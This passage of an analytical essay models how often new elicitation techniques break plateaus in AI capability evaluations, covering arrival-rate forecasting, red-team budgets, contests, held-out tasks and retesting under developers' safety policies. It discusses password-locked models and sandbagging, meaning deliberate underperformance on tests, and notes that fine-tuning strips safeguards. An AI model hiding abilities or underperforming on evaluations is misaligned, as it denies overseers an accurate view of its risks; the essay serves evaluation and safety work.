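e^(−rh) · Σ [rh(1 − q)]^k/k! = e^(−rh) · e^(rh(1 − q)) = e^(−rhq),

so the chance that at least one arrival closes the gap within time h is

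1 − e^(−rhq).

The table uses an arrival rate of one technique a year and takes q from the half-normal distributions in the last section, which here describe the size of a single technique's gain.

| Scale of gains | q | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 1 | 42% | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| 2 | 69% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

One arrival a year means that 63% of plateaus get at least one serious attempt in a given year, which is near the top of the range guessed earlier. If only a third do, r is about 0.4, and the 19% falls to 8%.

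Using the average trend would give the evaluator a very different answer. At one arrival a year and a scale of 1, gains average 0.8 a year, so a smooth curve would reach 0.4 after six months and close the gap only after about a year. The 19% comes entirely from gains arriving in jumps.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found the same effect in a model of AI research. In their model, improvements arrive at random and each one speeds up the search for the next, until at some random date capability goes to infinity and the model breaks down. They assume capability currently doubles about every 4.5 months. If each improvement is worth 1%, the chance of this happening within a year is about 1 in 10¹³. If each improvement doubles capability, the chance is 14%, and if each multiplies it by ten, the chance is 20%. They call these figures illustrations, not forecasts,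 but in any process of this type, larger improvements at the same average pace make early crossings more likely.

### Learning the rate from a few cases

Nobody knows r, so the evaluator has to estimate it from past events. If n events occurred in T years, the likelihood is proportional to r^n e^(−rT). A common default for the prior is the Jeffreys prior, here proportional to 1/√r, which leads to the same forecasts whether one works with the rate or with the average wait. The probabilities in this prior don't add up to a finite number, but those in the posterior do as soon as T is above zero. The posterior is a gamma distribution with mean (n + ½)/T. Averaging e^(−rh) over it gives the chance of no event in a further time h, so the chance of at least one is

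1 − (T/(T + h))^(n + ½).

For four overturns in four years and a horizon of six months, this is 1 − (4/4.5)^4.5, or 41%. If she knew for certain that the rate was one a year, the probability would be 39%, so averaging over her uncertainty barely changes the central forecast. But that uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval for the rate of 0.34 to 2.4 a year, which corresponds to probabilities of 16% to 70% over six months. The formula never gives zero, and with no overturns in four years it gives 6%.

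The last section's rule, that a plateau will last about as long again as it already has, gives a chance of a break of h/(t + h). This is the formula above with an exponent of 1, as if the record contained half an event. The evaluator's plateau is 20 days old and nobody has broken it, so the Jeffreys version has an exponent of ½ and gives a 68% chance of a break within 180 days, compared with 90% under the rule. With so little observing time, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of prior.

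The figure of four overturns in four years is more doubtful than the arithmetic. The four are the earlier cases, from 2022 to 2026, that followed a measured plateau. Counting only the two large ones would give 26%. Starting the period at the first case also guarantees that the record begins with an event, and leaving that case out of the original four gives 34%.

The largest problem is the choice of T. Because the four cases concern different models and different tests, T should be the total time for which comparable plateaus stood and someone could have overturned them. If there were ten such plateaus throughout the four years, T is 40 plateau-years, and any one of them has a 5% chance of being overturned in the next six months. If there were a hundred, the chance is 0.6%. The 41% is the chance that another plateau of this kind is overturned somewhere, and the evaluator can't apply it to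 her own model without knowing how many plateaus were at risk.

### Small gains that add up

The formula counts only single techniques that close the whole gap. Two techniques worth 0.45 each would also get the evaluator's model to 60% if their gains added in log-odds. In that case the forecast is too low, by an amount that depends on the size of typical gains. With one arrival a year and a scale of 1, allowing gains to add raises the six-month chance only from 19% to 20%. With four arrivals a year and a scale of 0.5, the single-arrival formula still gives 19%, but the chance that the gains together reach 0.81 is about 42%.

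Researchers do combine techniques successfully. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, further training on carefully cleaned scientific text improved results on maths tests as much as increasing training compute more than 67-fold. Adding a majority vote over many answers raised the equivalent increase to more than 2,000-fold on two of the tests. These figures share the weaknesses of all such conversions, but the increase is large. The combined gain will often be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, though, because two techniques may fix the same failures. If gains never combined, the single-arrival formula would be exactly right.

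### Techniques that come in clusters

One new technique tends to lead to others. *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (2010) models each invention as pairing with an existing one and producing a random number of offspring. In the simpler branching process it builds on, every invention has μ offspring on average. If μ is below 1, every family (an invention and all its descendants) eventually dies out, with 1/(1 − μ) members on average, while above 1 a family may grow forever.

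Clustering makes the simple forecast too high in quiet periods and too low just after an arrival. Suppose techniques still average one a year but always arrive in pairs. The six-month chance then falls from 19% to 15% if the two succeed or fail independently, and to 10% if they succeed or fail together. But if a technique has just appeared and the evaluator expects one follow-up in the next six months, in addition to the usual average of 0.5 arrivals, the chance is about 47%.

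There is good evidence that advances come in bursts. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks, and counted a solution as a record if it beat all earlier ones for its task. Unlike in a Poisson process, most attempts in every field fell within a few long droughts, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it tended to wait for the next.

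Their explanation is that people search in two ways. Occasionally someone starts afresh with a completely new solution, and the rest of the time people refine one component of the current best until it improves, then move on to another. If a task has had n attempts, of which the last Q set no record, the chance of no record in the next w attempts is roughly

1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q).

After 1,000 attempts, a task whose last record was 10 attempts ago has about a 50% chance of a new record within the next 10 attempts. If the last record was 200 attempts ago, the chance is about 6%.

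An evaluator can't use these numbers directly. Yin and Wang measured waits in attempts instead of months, so a plateau could last for years without adding to the count if nobody was working on it. They also counted every improvement as a record, however small, and a long run of tiny records would not get her model to 60%.

The evidence for memory is weaker in M'Hamdi and Jeong's electronics data, which do use calendar years. The chance of an advance seemed to fall with the time since the last one (p = 0.048), but the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.72) when they compared the record with random reshufflings that let the underlying rate drift slowly over the decades. A slowly changing rate can look much like memory. The difference matters for forecasting, because a long gap lowers the chance of an advance if the process has memory, but may reflect reduced effort if the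 rate is drifting.

### Fewer easy ideas and more people looking for them

If the best ideas come first, a constant rate overstates how easily new techniques improve on earlier ones, and the forecast of danger is too high. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the basic result. If researchers have tried K ideas, and the quality of each is an independent draw from the same distribution, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, because each idea is equally likely to be the best. After ten techniques, the next has about a 10% chance of being the best, and after a hundred about 1%.

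Each new technique can be combined with the existing ones, which makes further gains more likely. If people can include or leave out each of ten techniques, there are 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh adds another 1,024. If every combination were an independent draw, the best of all 2,048 would be equally likely to be new or old. Each new technique would then have an even chance of raising the maximum, but only if someone tested all its combinations. Most combinations are also bad. Jones repeats a remark that the economist George Akerlof is said to have made in a seminar: "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Progress is probably limited by how many combinations people can test, and cheap AI labour could loosen that limit.

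In Yin and Wang's data, records came more often than the 1/K rule predicts but less often than they would if every attempt had the same chance of setting one. In their model, the chance of a record falls roughly as 1/ln n, where n is the number of attempts. It halves between 100 attempts and 10,000, whereas under the 1/K rule it would fall by a factor of a hundred.

The number of people searching for ideas has also grown, which tends to raise the flow of ideas. Jones discusses a model by Samuel Kortum in which ideas get harder to find but the growing number of researchers keeps the flow of valuable ideas constant. That would justify a constant r. But annual counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially, which Jones takes as support for his own model, in which the flow of ideas grows.

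According to Davidson and colleagues, many techniques become effective only when a model is large enough, so a better model can also make old techniques work. A rate estimated from one fixed model would therefore be too low for a developer whose safety margin has to cover its next release. The evaluator's model has fixed weights. If the recorded successes come from stronger models, the same techniques may fail on hers, and her q is too high. A newer model can still help an older one by writing its plans, as o1-preview did for GPT-4o, or by generating training data for it. In one of the surveyed cases, training a small model on detailed explanations from a larger one helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

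### Is the rate rising?

AI systems now do part of the work of finding techniques, so r may be increasing. Over short horizons, future growth in r matters less than estimating its current value correctly. If r is 1 a year today and doubles every year, the six-month chance rises only from 19% to 22%. But if r has already been doubling every year and the evaluator estimates it from four arrivals over the last four years, the current rate is about 3 a year rather than the average of 1, and the six-month chance should be 52%.

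Li and colleagues modelled the arrival of improvements with a rate that rises with capability, so large improvements raise it more than small ones. They calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell a rising rate from a constant one, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, and the observer has seen fewer than that.

| Size of each improvement | Rise in the rate after each | Improvements needed | Expected time to see them |
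|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 130 | 6.6 months |
| 10% | 4% | 30 | 11.4 months |
| Doubling | 31% | 9 | 17.3 months |
| Tenfold | 145% | 5 | 24.9 months |

Small changes in each wait add up quickly, because the evidence for a rising rate grows roughly as n³ after n improvements. The table is still a best case, because the observer knows the starting rate and the exact rise to look for, and she sees every improvement as it happens. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, which would turn 9 into about 14. If she also doesn't know how large a rise to look for, no fixed number is enough, since the rise could always be too small to detect. Four plateau cases are fewer than any row of the table requires.

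A forecaster might instead look at broader measures of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. The best models improved linearly, by 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45 to 0.67). A compound Poisson process with a constant rate r also rises linearly on average, at r times the mean gain, so the data up to late 2025 are compatible with a constant r. They are also compatible with other explanations, since each point is a new model and much of the gain comes from larger training runs. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had begun to improve about twice as fast, which suggests an acceleration. If techniques were also arriving twice as fast, the evaluator's 19% would become 34%.

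More direct evidence exists on research effort, but it is hard to convert into a rate. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that, by mid-August 2026, its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Suppose people alone would produce one arrival a year. If an agent's day were as productive as a person's, r would be 4.1 and the six-month chance 58%. If it were a tenth as productive, r would be 1.3 and the chance 24%. OpenAI notes that growth in computing power confounds its figures and that people still steer the work. Li and colleagues treat the figures as signs of activity and don't estimate effective research labour from them.

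Counting outputs can overstate progress. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The number of manuscripts doesn't show how many were breakthroughs, and a count of proposed elicitation techniques would include many that don't work.

### Can anyone see a technique coming?

A Poisson process models the arrival of techniques the evaluator can't predict, but she can already name one candidate, reinforcement learning, and the forecast should include it. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will try it within six months and a 42% chance that it would then reach 60%, it gives a 21% chance of reaching 60% on its own. Combining this with the 19% chance from techniques she hasn't thought of gives 36%, provided that r no longer includes the techniques on her list.

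Her list could include techniques that researchers have shown to work on small models, as Lim and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. But a technique can work on small models and fail on large ones, or the reverse. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the smallest PaLM model's GSM8K score and tripled the largest model's, so someone who had tried it only on the smallest would have dropped it.

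She could also list published techniques that nobody has combined. Five techniques give only 26 combinations of two or more, so a team could go through them all and discard the pointless ones. This kind of sign is probably the most useful, because the techniques are public and each has a measured gain.

A technique that only one developer uses is harder to spot. Sometimes a published score reveals it, as when GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own context management than with the standard scaffold. Yin and Wang's contests suggest that secrecy slows the rate of new records. One series of programming competitions originally showed everyone the leading solutions from the start, but later hid them for the first two days. Over the same length of time, the open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the hidden ones. In closed data-science contests, the current record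 holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/n. Keeping a technique secret therefore slows most outsiders, but its owner keeps improving it, and outsiders may catch up quickly once it becomes public.

Such signs have limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that models became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step, after showing no gradual improvement as they grew. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

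Signs can also make a forecaster overconfident. The 20 market indicators that worsened M'Hamdi and Jeong's forecasts for electronic components also made the high forecasts much too high. With the indicators, the model gave 122 forecasts between 20% and 30%, of which 11% came true, and 40 between 30% and 40%, of which 10% came true. An evaluator who notices a promising technique in a new paper could easily make the same mistake, so she should record the signs she relied on and how often an overturn followed.

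### Testing the model on the past

To backtest an arrival model, a forecaster would list plateaus with the date and level at which someone first measured each. She would pick a past date, estimate r and the scale of gains using only what was known then, and forecast how likely each plateau was to break in the next six months. Then she would move the date forward and repeat. M'Hamdi and Jeong did this for 19 successive years. Even with 270 advances in their data, the results varied considerably from year to year. In 2009 the test sample contained only four advances, and the indicators lowered all four in the ranking.

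Elicitation has far fewer cases. To distinguish a true 19% chance of a break within six months from a 10% chance, with a 5% risk of error either way, the forecaster would need about 160 independent forecasts, or 40 plateaus followed for two years. Even this is optimistic, because one technique can work on many models, so plateaus don't break independently. Suppose a developer has 100 models on plateaus like the evaluator's and every new technique reaches all of them at once. The forecast of 19 breaks in six months is right on average, but there is a 61% chance that no technique arrives and nothing breaks, and a single arrival would typically break about 42. A backtest on these 100 models would amount to one or two observations of the rate, however many rows it had.

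Hindsight is a further source of error. A forecaster in 2026 knows that reasoning models arrived in 2024, and it is hard for her to ignore this when choosing the plateaus, the threshold or the prior. Someone else could fix these choices in advance, but the list of plateaus would still come from papers, and few papers report a plateau that nobody later broke.

Open-weight models offer a way around some of these problems. A team could take a model released in 2023, elicit it with that year's methods until the curve was flat, and then apply later techniques in order of publication. The weights would stay the same, the date of each technique would be known, and failures would be recorded along with successes. The experiment would measure q fairly well for the techniques it included, but it would still underestimate r because it would leave out techniques that companies have kept private.

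## How much should evaluators spend trying to break a plateau, and when should they test again?

Wider priors and arrival models both depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. An evaluator can replace some of the guesswork by reserving part of her budget for a team that tries to beat her plateau. The team should be people who didn't build the scaffold, and their only task is to get the model to 60% by some other means. If they succeed, she knows that the model's ceiling is at least 60%. She learns more from a failure if the team tried many different methods.

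### Depth and breadth

Suppose she has forty more engineer-days. She could spend them on depth, meaning more work on the same scaffold. By her own curve, this would add less than 0.2 points, and she could learn more only about C₁. Or she could spend them on breadth, with ten days on each of four untried techniques. If each has the 15% chance of reaching 60% that she gave reinforcement learning, and the chances are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one reaches it.

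After ten days, a team that spread its budget thinly and went by current scores would drop the slow version of reinforcement learning described earlier, even though it eventually reaches 70%. A saturating fit is useful here because the team wants the ceiling of the same technique that produced the data. The scores on days 0, 5 and 10 would be 0%, 20.5% and 35%, and the three-score formula gives a ceiling of 70%. If the last score were two points too low or too high, the formula would give 53% or 105%. These are poor estimates, but even the low one is a good reason to continue.

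The team also needs a rule for what counts as a different technique, since thirty versions of one prompt still test only one technique. An evaluator could ask for at least one serious attempt with each family of methods on AISI's list, plus further training.

AISI's protocol is mostly about running each such experiment properly. Its checklist includes a baseline, a pilot study and a specific type of analysis, and researchers are expected to fix egregious failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. They report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Evaluators with a breadth budget also need the negative results to know how many attempts have failed to break a plateau.

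### Thirty failed tries

Suppose each serious attempt with a new technique has the same independent chance p of reaching 60%. The chance that thirty attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰, which equals 5% when p is 9.5%. After thirty failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is below 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, 10%.

Thirty failed tries give only a weak bound on p, the chance that a single try breaks the plateau. If p is 1%, all thirty tries fail 74% of the time. Outsiders may make many more tries. If they make 500, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%. To have a 95% chance of finding such a technique before they do, the evaluator would need about 300 tries of her own.

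She can also estimate, without knowing p, the chance that outsiders have a better technique than hers. If her 30 tries and their 500 are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the 530 is equally likely to produce the highest score, as in Jones's argument about ideas. The chance that an outsider has the best technique is then 500/530, or 94%. She would need 500 tries to lower that chance to 50% and 9,500 to lower it to 5%. Most of the outsiders' improvements might be small enough for a safety margin to cover.

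These numbers help explain why Google DeepMind has no fixed rule for how much elicitation to do. Shah and colleagues define the goal as the score a model could reach with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make, but they see "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done." They warn that if a company deploys a model widely after little elicitation, someone may later find a technique that shows the safeguards were too weak.

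The required effort also depends on who the outsiders are. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably elicit more from a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than governments, whose abilities are classified. They add that a government may not bother to elicit capabilities from a model that is no better than its own experts, unless the model could automate dangerous work on a large scale.

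### Tries that fail together

All of this assumes the tries are independent, but tries by one team are not, because its members share tools, habits and any misunderstanding of the task. Suppose one team in ten has the know-how this model needs. Each try by such a team succeeds 10% of the time, and tries by the other teams never succeed. Averaged over all teams, p is still 1%.

| Who makes the tries | Chance of at least one success |
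|---|---|
| 30 teams, one try each | 26% |
| 10 teams, three tries each | 24% |
| One team, 30 tries | 10% |
| One team, 500 tries | 10% |
| 50 teams, ten tries each | 97% |

A single team's chance of success can't exceed 10%, however long it works, because there is only a 10% chance that it was the right team to hire. In the extreme case where a team's tries all succeed or fail together, thirty failures are only as informative as one, and one failure shows only that p is below 95%.

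Two of the chain-of-thought researchers couldn't write the prompt for reversing a list, but a third could, which suggests that people differ in this way.

### Contests

Evaluators can get attempts from many teams by running a contest. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two hacking competitions that their organisation, Palisade Research, opened to AI agents in March 2025. The smaller one had 20 puzzles, lasted 48 hours and offered $7,500 in prizes.

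Palisade chose puzzles that it expected AI to solve about half the time, judging by its own agent. That agent used the design that Turtayev and colleagues had used to raise the score on InterCode-CTF. It solved 14 of the 20 puzzles, but four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. One of those four was also Palisade's, off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of puzzle.

The results give some support to breadth. One team spent about 500 hours on its scaffold and another spent 17, and both solved 19 puzzles. But the second team spent its 17 hours adapting Claude Code and another existing scaffold. And with scores this close to the maximum, the contest couldn't measure how much the first team's extra hours had helped.

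The larger competition, with 62 puzzles, was hard enough to separate the agents. The 500-hour scaffold solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to connect to other machines, which about two-thirds of the puzzles required. All three agents shared this weakness, so they were worth much less than three independent attempts.

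An evaluator couldn't copy this format exactly. The contests compared whole agents instead of scaffolds around one fixed model, so the gaps between entries may come partly from the models. Recruitment was also difficult. Palisade invited 14 groups to the smaller contest, including nine security start-ups, and two accepted. Uninvited teams brought the number of outside AI teams to five, and five independent failures would only show that p is below 45%. Only one outside AI team entered the larger competition.

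The prize money also understates the cost. The team that spent 500 hours would have earned $15 an hour even if it had won the whole pool, so it presumably had other reasons to take part. People would have fewer such reasons to work on a private test suite for an unknown model.

An open contest is a problem if the ability being tested is dangerous, because the winning entry would show others how to elicit it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that evaluators' own work might produce systems riskier than the ones they started with. Open contests therefore suit harmless puzzles better than, say, questions about pathogens, for which an evaluator would probably have to hire several vetted teams and keep them apart.

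### What a failure is worth

A failed attempt to beat the plateau is worthwhile if it could change what the developer does. Take the earlier example, in which safeguards mean a loss of one unit and the developer adds them whenever the chance that someone brings the model to 60% is above 5%. Suppose that chance is initially 10%, as it was with a prior of scale 0.5. Suppose also that if a route to 60% exists, outsiders will find it, and each of the evaluator's tries has a 1% chance of finding it.

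| Independent tries | Chance of finding a route that exists | Chance of 60% after every try fails | Average saving, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 7.6% | 0 |
| 75 | 53% | 5.0% | 0.01 |
| 150 | 78% | 2.4% | 0.48 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.81 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.89 |

The saving is measured against always adding safeguards. With 30 tries it is zero, because the developer would add the safeguards even if every try failed. The evaluator needs about 75 tries before failing all of them could change the decision, and most of the benefit comes between 75 and 300 tries. If she starts at 42%, the figure for a scale of 1, she needs about 260 tries before the decision could change.

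At ten engineer-days each, 300 tries would take one engineer about 13 years. If the safeguards are a cheap filter that bothers few users, it makes more sense to install it. If the alternative is to withhold the model altogether, 13 engineer-years may be worth spending for a large company.

The calculation depends heavily on the 1% chance that each try finds an existing route, which is a guess. If that chance were 10%, 8 failed tries would be enough to change the decision from an initial 10% probability that a route exists, and 25 would be enough from an initial 42%. She can't tell from her own failures which chance is right, because she would also fail if no route existed.

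### Models with a planted ability

Evaluators can estimate a team's chance of finding a way to elicit an ability by giving it a model known to have one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) uses models that researchers trained to show certain abilities only if the prompt contains a password. The researchers measure what a model can do with the password, then try to recover the ability without it, as an evaluator would have to. Because they already know what the model can do, they can tell whether it lacks an ability or they have failed to elicit it.

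These models' hidden abilities are very hard to recover with prompts, but fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality examples was often enough, even when the examples came from a narrow field. When the researchers had no examples but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning also often recovered high performance, though somewhat less reliably. A team that tried thirty clever prompts but couldn't train the model might have missed these abilities.

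An evaluator could mix such models in with the real one and count how many of the hidden abilities her team finds. In the example above, a failed search can change the decision only if the team's chance of finding an existing route is at least 53%. If the team found six of ten planted abilities, its estimated success rate would be 60%, but the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 88%.

This estimate is probably too high, because planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a trial in which one team examined ten models for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Training-based elicitation worked well, but the paper warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals of their own. It gives no detection rates because the trial was so small. A planted ability is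 also one that the model already has, so recovering it is weak evidence that a team could find a technique that lets a model do something new.

Outside evaluators often can't train the model themselves. The AI Security Institute says it needs access to a fine-tuning service, a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a way to switch off other safeguards. It also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's staff about which elicitation techniques work. These discussions would help with techniques that only the developer knows, which outside teams are unlikely to try on their own.

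Fine-tuning has limits too. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can't train a model on examples that don't exist, such as examples of an undiscovered type of software flaw. More access to the model may not help evaluators elicit abilities that have no training examples.

### Tasks held back from the search

The more techniques a team tries, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck. Suppose thirty techniques all have a true success rate of 40%, and the team tries each once on the same 146 tasks. If the errors are independent, the best of the thirty will score about 48% on average, and the best of 500 would score about 52%. A team that reported this score would wrongly claim to have beaten the plateau.

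The remedy is to report the final score on tasks that nobody used in the search. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a group of government bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand
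- 70–80% of the tasks for comparing and adjusting techniques
- 20–30% of the tasks for the final score, which evaluators don't look at until the adjusting is over

It calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, which would give the number of tries needed for the arithmetic.

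Under this guidance, the evaluator might split her 200 tasks into sets of 4, 146 and 50, which leaves a small final set. One attempt at each of 50 tasks measures a 40% success rate only to within about 14 points either way, so a technique that truly reached 60% could score below 50%. Repeated attempts reduce the uncertainty about those 50 tasks but not about tasks in general, so she should write more tasks before she pays for many tries. The guidance presents its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks in a set usually matters more.

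### Testing again

Even 300 tries would cover only the techniques that exist today. Instead of forecasting the next technique, the evaluator can wait for it and test the model again. This works if she learns of it in time and the developer can still act on the result.

An evaluator could retest on a schedule or whenever a promising technique appears. If she tests every six months and techniques appear at random times, she will try each one three months after it appears, on average. If she retests whenever one appears, the delay could shrink to the length of the test. The AI Security Institute expects a standard test with manual elicitation to take one to two weeks, and the most intensive tests to take several weeks. In practice she would want to combine the two approaches, because scheduled tests would catch techniques that nobody noticed.

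The institute's list of reasons to retest includes changes to the system and developments elsewhere. A developer might connect a model to a new tool, let it handle longer inputs, or allow customers to fine-tune it. Other people might release a new agent scaffold or discover a new way to bring out a model's abilities.

The order of testing could defeat the purpose of retesting, though. To save time, the institute starts with quick automated tests and moves to slower ones if the results are concerning or surprising. If the quick tests use last year's scaffold, a model on a plateau will score the same as before, and the institute won't run the slower tests. The institute lists false negatives in the quick tests as an open problem. When a new technique prompts a retest, the quick tests have to include that technique.

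Retesting also can't find a method that its inventor keeps secret, and it may come too late even for a public one. Developers often hope to see weaker warning signs before a model becomes dangerous, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that a better elicitation method could raise the warning signs and the dangerous ability at the same time. The evaluator would then find the model below the level of concern at one test and well past it at the next.

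### Schedules and margins in company policies

Safety margins are supposed to cover gains made between tests. METR's example protocol calls for a margin, and METR's GPT-4 experiment shows how hard it is to choose the size. If the margin equaled the gain from METR's scaffolds, it would allow for a rise from 40% to about 49%, and the evaluator's model would pass. The model would fail if the margin equaled the gain from OpenAI's further training, which would allow for a rise to 84%.

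Companies often express the margin in months or in effective compute, which counts improvements in methods as extra training compute. According to Shah and colleagues, the developer sets a pass mark on the tests that indicates the model is still that far from the dangerous level, so there is time to prepare safeguards.

The 2023 policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked for tests every three months, a sixfold buffer in effective compute and 1% of compute for elicitation. That 1% would have covered most of the further training in Davidson and colleagues' survey, but some of the surveyed techniques were each strong enough to use up the sixfold buffer.

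Anthropic reviewed its compliance with this policy in October 2024 and found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers. Tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company said its methods couldn't predict such buffers with confidence. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days late because it was improving the elicitation. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. That may be right, since chain-of-thought seems to help newer models less, but the tests couldn't have shown it.

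The revised policy extended the interval between tests to six months of accumulated improvements after training, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic said that testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of quality. Frequent retesting leaves less time to try new techniques, so two rushed rounds with the old ones may find less than one longer round that includes new ones. The revision also replaced the 1% and the sixfold buffer with a requirement to match the effort expected from adversaries, plus informal estimates of how later research would affect the results.

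The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July relies on published arguments about risk instead of a fixed buffer. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, including older ones. Between reports, it will publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed. Neither condition mentions a new elicitation technique for a model that customers already use, so Anthropic might not analyse the effects of such a technique until the next regular report, unless it chose to act sooner. As with the sixfold buffer, nobody has a reliable way to calculate the margin in the EU Code of Practice.

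A large enough margin avoids the problem for weak models. *Safety Cases* gives the example of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe no matter what scaffold it uses. But the paper rates this kind of argument as weak in the long run, because models that can do a large share of human work will probably have some of the dangerous abilities. As models improve, there is less room for a margin, and evaluators have to rely more on searching for better techniques and on retesting.

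### After the weights are public

A developer that keeps the weights private can respond to a bad retest result by adding filters, restricting who uses the model or withdrawing it. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't take the model back, but retest results can still be used to warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model. Safeguards built into the model then offer little protection because, as Shah and colleagues note, fine-tuning removes them easily.

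Suppose a developer accepts a 5% chance that someone brings the model to 60% before the developer can next act. If it retests every six months, it can tolerate one sufficiently powerful technique about every ten years on average. If the weights are public and people use them for five years, it can tolerate one about every hundred years. The evaluator forecasts one new technique a year, each with a 42% chance of being powerful enough, which works out to one powerful enough technique about every two and a half years. That is about 4 times too frequent if the developer retests every six months, and about 40 times too frequent if the weights are public.

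Five years may overstate the danger, because a better model may be available by then, making the old one less useful to an attacker. But public weights also remove the evaluator's advantages over attackers, such as access to fine-tuning. The developer has to do its whole search for better techniques before release, in competition with everyone who will ever work on the model.

Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that a determined government could steal the weights of leading models. A plan that relies on retesting therefore also relies on the developer's security, and it could fail without evaluators knowing, because a thief would have no reason to disclose the theft.
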